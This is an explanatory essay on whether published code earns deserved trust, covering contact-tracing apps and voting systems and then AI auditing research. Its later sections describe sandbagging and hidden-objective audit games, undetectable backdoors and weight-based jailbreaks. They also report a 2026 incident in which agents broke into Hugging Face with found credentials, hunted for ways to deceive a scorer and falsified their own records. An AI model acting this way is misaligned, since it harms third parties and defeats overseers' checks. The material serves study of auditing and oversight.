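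## Whether published code raised public trust, and whether the trust was deserved

*A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* gives the common argument that publishing an app's code improves trust in the system because researchers can examine it. More trust could mean that experts trust the app more, that people who will never read the code trust it more, or that more people install it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because whether people install an app may not depend on whether they trust it.

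### Experts who read the code

Technical users value open code, but many also trust software because of who supports it. *I inherently just trust that it works* (2024) reports how such users judge software for differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that the results reveal little about any one person. One participant would use the software only after reading the code. Others preferred one open-source project because Harvard supported it. The researchers concluded that even in this group, vetted code does not create trust by itself.

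Geoffrey Huntley, who had organised the volunteer review of Australia's COVIDSafe app, stopped supporting the app in early May 2020. He said the government's failure to fix privacy problems had broken his trust, according to The New Daily's *Government’s lack of honesty on virus app is a problem*. The government had not yet released the code, so he was relying on what the volunteers had learned by reverse-engineering the app.

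Vanessa Teague also judged the government more by its response than by the flaws. She told The New Daily that some imperfection was normal in a rushed project. She was worried because Australia had released a new version with "much prettier graphics" but without a repair that Singapore had already made. Huntley and Teague were both responding to evidence about the system and its owner, as warranted trust requires.

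Another developer, Jessica Glenn, was more positive after the release, telling Sadler that the published code matched what reviewers had found in the app. She called it "innocuous" and said she had seen no malicious code or intentional overreach. Her assessment is compatible with Huntley's verdict, since a government can have good intentions and still be slow to fix its software. But someone who can't read code would have heard one expert reject the app and another call it harmless.

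### What the public made of "open source"

The most direct evidence about the public comes from Germany. Häring, Gerlitz and colleagues (2021), in *Never ever or no matter what*, surveyed 744 smartphone owners just before the release of the Corona-Warn-App, whose code was already online. Participants rated how 23 statements about the app would affect their willingness to use it. The researchers then estimated whether each statement would move people towards using the app or away from it:

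| Statement about the app | Log odds | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| It would warn me after a risky contact | 1.52 | 4.6 |
| Independent security experts would check it | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Technical measures would protect the data | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| The Federal Office for Information Security would check it | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| A new law would protect the data | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| It would be open source | −0.12 | 0.9 |
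| Only the law would stop the government misusing the data for surveillance | −0.53 | 0.6 |
| Nearby hackers could learn that I had tested positive | −1.48 | 0.2 |

The estimated effect of open source is so close to zero that it could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.10 in log odds, where zero means no effect. Even an effect at the top of that range would raise the odds by only about a tenth, while a check by independent experts roughly tripled them.

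The result probably reflects the term "open source" more than the effect of publishing code, since people are unlikely to feel reassured by a term they don't understand. The statement didn't explain the term, and it received more "don't know" answers than any other. Three quarters of the participants had no specialised computing skills, and more than half of those who had heard of the app wrongly thought it would use location services.

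Publishing code may also raise trust indirectly, in a way that would appear in this survey as an effect of the experts. If open code leads to independent reviews and people hear about them, publication is partly responsible for the benefit. But appointed reviewers could provide the same reassurance without publishing anything. The German wording was also only a promise that experts would check the app, so participants approved of a review before knowing its result.

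Every respondent rated every statement, so the survey could not compare people who were told the code was open with people who were not. Häring and colleagues also warn that their log odds are probably upper bounds.

In a separate model of who planned to use the app, trust in the government was a strong predictor. People who fully trusted the government had about 6.6 times the odds of planning to use the app compared with people who had a neutral view. This is a correlation, and the figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in Britain. Their survey of 1,001 people in December 2020, reported in *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*, found that people who trusted the institutions involved, such as the government and the health service, also tended to trust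 the app.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers ran many experiments on the design of tracing apps but rarely asked about code. They usually used conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented apps whose features vary at random. People's choices show how much each feature matters to them.

*Adoption Rates for Contact Tracing App Configurations in Germany* (Buder, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2020) tested how 11 app features affected the preferences of 1,472 people. Who ran the app mattered most and explained 21.8% of the differences in preference. Participants preferred an independent research institute and liked international technology companies least. Experts had argued for weeks about whether the data should stay on the phone or go to a central server, but this explained only 6.0%. The predicted share of people who would use the app ranged from 30.2% to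 69.4%, depending on its features. The study did not include open code among the features it tested.

*Predicted Adoption Rates of Contact Tracing App Configurations* (Wiertz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) used the same method with 2,061 people in Britain. It predicted that 51.1% would use the app the government seemed to be planning. The predicted rate was slightly higher, at 54.6%, for an intrusive "Big Brother" version, because it offered faster access to COVID-19 tests. It was 73.5% for a version run by the health service, with priority testing and better privacy. These figures assume ideal conditions, since every participant had heard of the app and thought about it.

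American experiments also left out open code. *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* varied six app features, including the developer and where the app stored its data. *Exploring Privacy and Incentives Considerations in Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Ayalon, Turjeman and Redmiles, 2023) varied seven, including accuracy, privacy and battery use, in a study of 1,521 people. According to Häring and colleagues, *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App* (2020) found that expected health benefits and other people's willingness to use an app explained intentions to install it better than the app's design did.

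Some studies examined transparency in what people were told about the apps, rather than in the code. *The Role of Transparency, Trust, and Social Influence on Uncertainty Reduction* surveyed 1,003 Germans before and after the app's release and linked adoption to how open and accurate they found the information about it. A clear leaflet could give that impression even if the code were secret. In Louisiana, researchers randomly varied the text of real online advertisements for a tracing app, including statements about privacy and data collection. An appeal to the common good attracted more clicks than an appeal to personal benefit (LFPH, 2021). *Information Safety Assurances Increase Intentions to Use COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* found the effect stated in its title, but an assurance can raise trust even if it is false.

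A recent Swiss experiment shows how hard such effects can be to detect. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, let 205 people use a chatbot about upcoming referendums, then asked them to donate their conversations to train an open-source AI model. Some first saw a label explaining where the data came from and how it was protected. The label made no significant difference, but 91.7% of participants donated and only about 17 refused, so it had little room to raise the rate. The model was open source for all participants, so the experiment didn't test the effect of openness itself.

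No published experiment appears to have randomly told some people that a tracing app's code was public and others that it was secret. If about half of people would use the app anyway, such an experiment would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to reliably detect a rise of three percentage points in use. A rise that small would still have meant almost two million more users in Germany. To find out whether the added trust was deserved, researchers would also have to tell some participants that reviewers had found serious flaws, and see whether their trust fell.

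Even good Swiss surveys from before and after 2019 could not isolate how publishing the internet voting code affected trust, because the code's release, the discovery of the flaws and the shutdown of internet voting came so close together. People may have lost trust because of the flaws or the shutdown, and might have lost more if they had learned that the code was secret.

The uncounted votes in Basel in 2026 revived the political argument over online voting. Franz Grüter, a member of parliament from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, had long opposed online voting and still did after five years of open code. He wanted the Chancellery to abandon the project and, according to Swissinfo, argued that even minor mishaps damage trust in democracy. His reaction doesn't show how ordinary voters felt.

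### Installing an app without trusting it

Uptake was no higher in countries that had been more open. Ayalon and colleagues report that about a month after release, uptake was 24% in Australia, 19% in Germany, 12% in Italy and 3% in France. Australia led this group even though Germany had been much more open. The countries also differed in their epidemics, advertising and trust in government, so these figures don't show that openness put people off.

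The figures are also inexact. *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* reports that 36% of Germans aged 18 to 77 had installed the app by 10 July 2020, almost twice the 19% in the other comparison. Part of the gap arises because the 36% figure excludes children and the oldest people, and survey participants may have been more willing than most to use the app. In Britain, people had downloaded the app more than 21 million times by February 2021, equal to 56% of smartphone owners over 16. But Dowthwaite and colleagues note that only 28% of people had actively used it in the period before their December survey.

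Payments can raise uptake without changing anyone's opinion of the code. Ayalon and colleagues cite two German field studies in which offering €1 to €10 led more people to install the app. Doubts about usefulness can also keep people from installing an app they consider safe. In a 2021 survey of 2,099 German smartphone users, described by the Hertie School, half agreed that they did not believe the app was useful.

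### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore broke its promise to use data from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing, and it did so without changing the app's code. The government had published a version of the code in April 2020. The app's privacy statement made the promise, and Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, repeated it in June.

On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister in the home affairs ministry, told parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. They already had this power under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand information of any kind. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of this law when he gave his assurance. He added that, as far as he knew, the police had used the power once, in a murder investigation.

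After a public outcry, parliament passed a law on 2 February that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused it could go to prison for up to two years. The law gave people more protection than they actually had in 2020, but less than the government had promised.

A programmer could have read every line of the app and missed this, but a criminal lawyer could have noticed it, since the Criminal Procedure Code was also public. A technical reviewer could have warned that the system would create records that the government could link to named people. Germany's decentralised design left much less data for the police to demand. Singapore's experience suggests that Germans in Häring and colleagues' survey had reason to dislike the idea of a system in which only the law, and no technical barrier, prevented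 surveillance.

The scandal had no visible effect on total uptake. About 78% of residents were using the app or a small portable token when Tan spoke, and 82% were by April. The government had announced that people would need one or the other to enter many public places, so even those who felt betrayed had a good reason to keep using it. In April 2020, when use was voluntary, uptake had been 19.3%.

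### Brazil after years of inspections

Brazil's electoral court let political parties, universities, the armed forces and other approved bodies inspect the voting machine code a year before the 2022 presidential election, instead of the usual six months. President Jair Bolsonaro continued to claim that the machines were open to fraud, and he repeated the claim to foreign ambassadors in July 2022.

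Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2022 by 49.1% to 50.9%. His party asked the electoral court to discard the votes from about 280,000 older machines because their logs all showed the same identification number, though other data still identified each machine. The party challenged only the runoff votes, even though the same machines had counted the first round, in which it won more seats in the lower house than any other party. The court rejected the request and fined the party's coalition.

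The defence ministry's inspectors reported no fraud, but said they could not rule out malicious code because their access was limited. That was probably true, as it would be of almost any short inspection, but the statement gave people who already suspected fraud a reason to keep suspecting it. Wider access would have weakened the complaint, though inspectors would still have needed to show that the code they read was the code on the machines.

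Good evidence for the result came from outside the code. Each machine prints its totals when voting ends, and officials post them at the polling station, so parties can add them up and compare them with the official count. On election day, officials take some machines out of use and test them with known votes in front of observers. These checks make large-scale fraud hard to hide, and nobody has produced credible evidence of it. However, Brazil has no paper record of each vote, so a recount can't detect a machine that recorded votes wrongly.

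Diego Aranha had wanted a printed record of votes for years. Bolsonaro wanted one too, and in August 2021 the lower house voted on a constitutional amendment to introduce it, but the amendment fell short of the required three-fifths majority. By then a sensible technical proposal had become tied to unfounded claims of fraud, which made it harder to discuss on its merits.

The distrust has lasted. Jornal de Brasília's *61% dizem que eleições foram limpas e justas; 30%, fraudadas, aponta Quaest* (2026) reports a poll published in November, the month after the latest general election, in which 30% of Brazilians considered the elections fraudulent. The figure was 22% among independents, so it must have been higher among people who take a political side. That would fit a distrust that depends more on politicians than on inspectors' findings.

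### Trust and trustworthiness in four cases

The same system can keep one promise and break another, so each case in this table concerns a single promise.

| | The system largely kept the promise | The system did not keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Many people trusted it | Germany's app: warn people without giving the government a record of their contacts | TraceTogether before January 2021: use the data only for contact tracing |
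| Many people distrusted it | Brazil's machines in 2022: count the votes correctly | Switzerland's sVote 2.1 after March 2019: let auditors detect altered votes |

Brazil is the least certain of these cases, because the evidence that votes were counted correctly is strong but incomplete. Germany's app also had flaws, including a server flaw that a GitHub researcher found, though nobody is known to have exploited it.

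Trust in TraceTogether was the most misplaced. Users had a clear official promise and published code, but they could not have learned from either that the police could obtain their data.

Australia's app doesn't fit a single category because people disagreed about it. About 5.3 million people had downloaded it when Huntley withdrew his support, and about six million had after a month, though most of them had probably never heard of him.

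### When hardly anyone reads the code

Publishing code could still build deserved trust if a few experts read it and everyone else relied on their judgment. People seem willing to follow experts. In *Drivers of downloading and reasons for not downloading COVID-19 contact tracing*, a Canadian survey, people who trusted COVID-19 information from a chief medical officer had 1.83 times the odds of downloading a tracing app, while those who relied most on internet searches had 0.38 times the odds. These are correlations, and medical officers are better known than code reviewers, but the results are consistent with the German preference for apps that experts have checked.

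The difficulty is that the public usually hears nothing from reviewers, and silence is weak evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that reviewers would find it with probability $q$. If they report nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

Ordinary open-source projects find about 6% of their flaws in three months. With $q = 0.06$, three months without a report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 48%, which gives little reason to trust the code. If a capable team that would find the flaw with probability 0.8 examines the whole system and reports none, the chance falls to 17%. People therefore need to know who examined the code and how thoroughly, as well as whether it was open to everyone.

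People also have to believe the reviewers. In Brazil, many of Bolsonaro's supporters distrusted the court that invited the inspectors, so a favourable report was unlikely to persuade them. In Australia, the experts' warnings competed with ministers' appeals for everyone to install the app.

Publication might also make developers more careful, since they know that others will read their work. The best counterexample is Scytl, which could have known from 2017 that Swiss law would require publication but still hadn't fully corrected the known trapdoor error two years later. Expecting outside readers may deter deliberate abuse better than it prevents mistakes. Glenn's finding that COVIDSafe contained no hidden surveillance is consistent with this, but it's impossible to tell from the code whether the developers were deterred or never intended any surveillance.

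The case for accountability is stronger, since publication exposed a repair that Scytl had not made. Reviewers can also hold an app's owner to account by taking the app apart. Australia fixed the long-lasting identifier within about a week of Huntley's public withdrawal. The publicity may have helped, though the update may already have been under way.

Proof of a flaw has little effect unless someone can make the system's owner act on it. The Swiss Federal Chancellery could refuse to license a voting system that broke its rules, but nobody made Georgia install the update for its ballot scanners.

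## AI auditing experiments: what more access lets outsiders find

Anyone who studied the Swiss voting code could point to the lines that created the trapdoor, but an AI model has no such lines. Its developers write a training program, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs fit the training data better. A basic training program takes at most a few thousand lines, while Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, has about 70 billion weights. The program describes the learning process, but what the model learns depends mostly on the data.

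An outsider who has a model's weights can run the model and calculate its answer to any question. But reading the weights doesn't show what those answers will be, the way reading source code can show what a program will do. Auditors therefore have to question the model, measure what happens inside it while it answers, or find out how the company made it.

### Four kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors also need outside-the-box access, for example to training processes, governance records and staff. The flaws in this table are illustrations, and some would show up at more than one level.

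| Access | What the auditor gets | A flaw it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | It agrees with users who are wrong |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | It gives wrong answers on a test while rating the right ones almost as likely |
| White-box | All internals, and permission to retrain the model | It has a dangerous skill that appears only after a little retraining |
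| Outside-the-box | Training data, logs, documents and interviews | Someone added documents to the training data to make it favour a product |

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), outside researchers usually have only black-box access, while companies' own teams have white-box access. Companies have some reason to limit outside access, since even word probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and design.

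### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to find a flaw by planting one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high training scores in ways its developers hadn't intended, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

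*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only question the model failed. This is what we would expect if access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance of it being the team with the least access would be one in four.

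People can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can understand. In one run, an agent used these tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The interpretability tools and the training data search mattered most for winning.

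A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick to their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. By the formula for independent readers, four agents with a 13% chance each would succeed about 43% of the time, so a large group of similar agents did about as well as four independent ones. Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents.

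### Models that hide and models that don't

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and others, that shows how badly an audit can go when someone has prepared the models to mislead the auditors. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password, and three honest models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were hiding their abilities.

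That team spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different questions and looking for signs of deception in the models' internals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that underperformed and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

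Retraining was more useful for repairing underperforming models than for identifying them. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. The game had only one team of auditors, so its results don't establish how often such audits fail.

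Samuel Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, did much better with models that made no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), he had two hours to sort three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two harmless ones. An automated tester had already held about 2,100 conversations with them, but its overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur because the incriminating conversations were lost among the rest. Bowman read some of the most suspicious conversations and identified all five models correctly. In one, a model's reasoning openly mentioned a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. Black-box testing can evidently catch a flaw this blatant if somebody reads the conversations, but Bowman already does this job at Anthropic, so his success is weaker evidence of what outsiders could find.

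Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in February 2026. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained each into a model in four ways, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

The investigator found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were also black-box. One had a second AI write varied opening passages for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another made the model write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the users it invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped with that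 behaviour.

White-box tools helped audits of some models and hurt audits of others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit with them. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

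This seems to contradict the Marks game, but the investigator had no access to the training data, which had been so useful there. It also overlooked clues from its tools. One model cheated on programming problems, and its internals pointed to the format of programming contests, yet the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have found more with the same access. In separate tests, *Activation Oracles* (2025) found that a tool for explaining internal activity matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks. Some of the winning "black-box" methods also require more access than an ordinary chat window, which doesn't let users change the format or write the beginning of the model's reply.

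In all these games, researchers had planted the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the kind of training they used leaves readable traces, which may make planted flaws easier to find than those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

### What access, queries and computing power are worth

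In a November 2026 study, Goyal, Cen and Ho examined how much an auditor's access matters compared with the number of queries it can make and the computing power it has to analyse the answers. Their auditor was a small neural network that learned to audit from examples with known answers. They trained it with many combinations of these resources and measured how well each combination worked.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
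|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
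| Size of the auditor's network | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | One hidden layer |

A classifier sorts inputs into groups, such as loan applications to approve or reject. A neural network does this in layers, each passing numbers to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. With the least access, the auditor saw only the final answer. The next level added a score or probabilities showing how strongly the model favoured that answer. Further levels added the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

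In the fairness audit, the auditor estimated the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Suppose an auditor simply counts approvals, and about half of all applications succeed. With two queries per group, the estimate will typically be off by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{2}+\frac{0.25}{2}} = 0.5$$

With 50 queries per group, the typical error falls to 0.1. The trained auditor was more accurate, but it also benefited from more queries, which cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when its network was reasonably large. More computing power cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a property of the answers, which the auditor could already see.

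The second audit involved a dishonest developer. An auditor might submit a loan application that the model would reject, and the developer might return the model's response to a very similar application that it would approve. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor rated a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

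An auditor who saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The auditor therefore needed more access to do better, but even with all these gains it averaged only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. More queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

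In the third audit, language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes following instructions to lie, which the auditor couldn't see. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With access to one hidden layer and 3,000 replies to learn from, the auditor scored 0.98.

That score depended on the auditor having seen the same kind of lie before. With full access and the most data, it averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had learned from but only 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. More data often made the auditor worse at recognising new kinds, probably because it became too specialised. The 0.67 figure is more relevant because someone auditing a new model can't know in advance what kinds of lies to expect.

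### An exchange rate for auditors

Goyal and colleagues also asked whether auditors could make up for limited access with more of another resource, such as queries. They looked for combinations of resources that gave equally good audits. For example, if 1,000 queries without access to the model's internals worked as well as 100 queries with it, an auditor could accept 900 extra queries in place of that access.

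For detecting lies, thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for having no access to a hidden layer. An auditor averaged 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer, although on the model from Mistral more data could close the gap. For detecting manipulated answers, no number of queries helped an auditor that saw only final answers. For assessing fairness, an auditor with enough queries and computing power could do almost as well as one with full access.

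This could help auditors negotiate with companies that don't want to reveal a model's internals. An auditor checking for discrimination could reasonably ask for more queries instead. But someone with full access has to measure the rate first, and it varied so much between the four language models that a figure from one could mislead auditors of another.

The first two audits were also very simple. Each classifier had five inputs, fewer than 900 weights and invented data. The auditor learned from more than a thousand similar models with known flaws, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The dishonest developer handed over genuine internals from another query, whereas a real one might fabricate them. The study also didn't vary access to the training data, the most useful resource in the Marks game, so it couldn't measure how much that access helps.

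### Backdoors that auditors can't feasibly detect

Even white-box access isn't enough to find some flaws. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that auditors have no practical way of detecting. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves loans. The company can then secretly sell loan applicants tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantee approval.

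One version of the attack works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check that changes the model's decision if the unimportant digits in an application form a valid signature for the rest of it. An auditor with black-box access would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist. An auditor who could look inside the model might notice the added check.

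Another version of the backdoor stays undetectable even with white-box access. Training starts from random numbers, and the company chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret, then does everything else honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of neural network, not for modern language models. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently. The other assumes that it is too hard to find a hidden group of points, all connected to each other, in a large random graph.

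sVote had a similar weakness, because each server chose the random exponent that became its trapdoor. The remedy is similar too. The bank could supply the random numbers itself or require proof that the company chose them properly.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is random and stays fixed during training. This layer turns the input $x$ into a much shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by a table of random numbers $A$. The trainer secretly chooses $A$ together with a change $z$ for which $Az$ is almost zero. Then

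$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x$ and $x+z$, so the model treats two different inputs as nearly identical. An honestly chosen table also has changes like $z$, but nobody can find them efficiently. The two kinds of table are so similar that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling them apart. Proving this similarity requires no cryptographic assumption, and only the trainer's advantage over everyone else depends on lattice problems being hard.

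Nobody has proved that the problems behind these backdoors are hard. But Bogdanov and colleagues rely on the same kind of lattice problem as post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Specialists examined such problems closely while setting the standards for post-quantum cryptography. The signature backdoor depends less on any single problem, because if one signature scheme were broken, an attacker could build the backdoor with another that was still secure.

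An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data has much less power than the trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns purely from how the attacker labels the examples. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the trigger, an auditor with 1,000 such examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the same trigger. But the auditor must already have examples of the trigger, so this helps reconstruct a backdoor rather than discover one.

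*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. The methods need only black-box access, but they work for only certain kinds of task. In general, an audit that finds nothing can't rule out a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer. Records of how the company chose its random numbers could be more informative than the weights.

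### What released weights have added

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone gets white-box access to it. Much auditing research depends on this. Taylor et al. and Sheshadri et al. both built their test models from Llama 3.3 70B, and Goyal et al. could examine the hidden layers of four language models without asking permission. But companies often publish the weights without the training data, so outsiders can't search the data for clues or repeat the training to check where the weights came from.

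Outsiders have also used released weights to find flaws. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues studied Vicuna, a chatbot with public weights. They used the weights to calculate which changes to a request would make a harmful answer more likely, then built strings of strange-looking text that got the chatbot to answer requests it normally refused. The same strings worked on some closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, so publishing one model's weights exposed a weakness in others.

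In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that their refusals depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When the researchers removed this pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. The discovery was valuable because it showed how shallow the safety training was, but anyone with the weights can use it to remove that training. Even if a company improves its next model, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, just as Dominion's update couldn't protect ballot records that were already public.

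## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so outsiders can study those models closely only by invitation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, began inviting evaluators to work in their offices. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Embedded evaluation is a form of appointed review, and its terms determine how much it can reveal. The terms mattered a great deal in an early test, a short investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

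### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible because the vulnerability didn't offer a way in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all got software from the same internal store, and some found traces of others there. On 8 July one agent started a message board by creating folders in the store and using their names as messages.

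*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened next. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate any flag, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained the wrong way.

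OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet. The next day agents began uploading malicious datasets, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, and they seem to have been looking mainly for clues about the scoring program rather than solutions to the exercises.

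### What three researchers established in six days

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about their data.

The extra visits made a large difference. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents wrote and did), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Because that selection favoured agents that joined the attack, it couldn't show how many stayed out. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent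 that was handing out hundreds of assignments to others.

The researchers then tested whether the new data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. If missing agents had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. This was a good check because it didn't rely on OpenAI's description of the data.

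The report is therefore convincing on the main facts about the agents' actions. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. The researchers also found that at least 96 agents had falsified parts of their own records by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and they couldn't rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

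Nobody could have read all this material. At normal speed, one person would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The researchers left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits from the company. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this could weaken the investigation.

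The choice of model is more worrying than the money, because about 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an attacker had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The agent that summarised this for the researchers didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies in the summaries but weren't confident that they would have detected any. It would have been useful to have another company's model read the transcripts too, though OpenAI would have had to let these confidential records outside the company or bring that model in.

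### What the investigation left out

The researchers couldn't query the main model behind the attack, an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own staff couldn't use it either. This was a sensible step after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented the researchers from testing whether the model would do the same again, or something worse, under different instructions.

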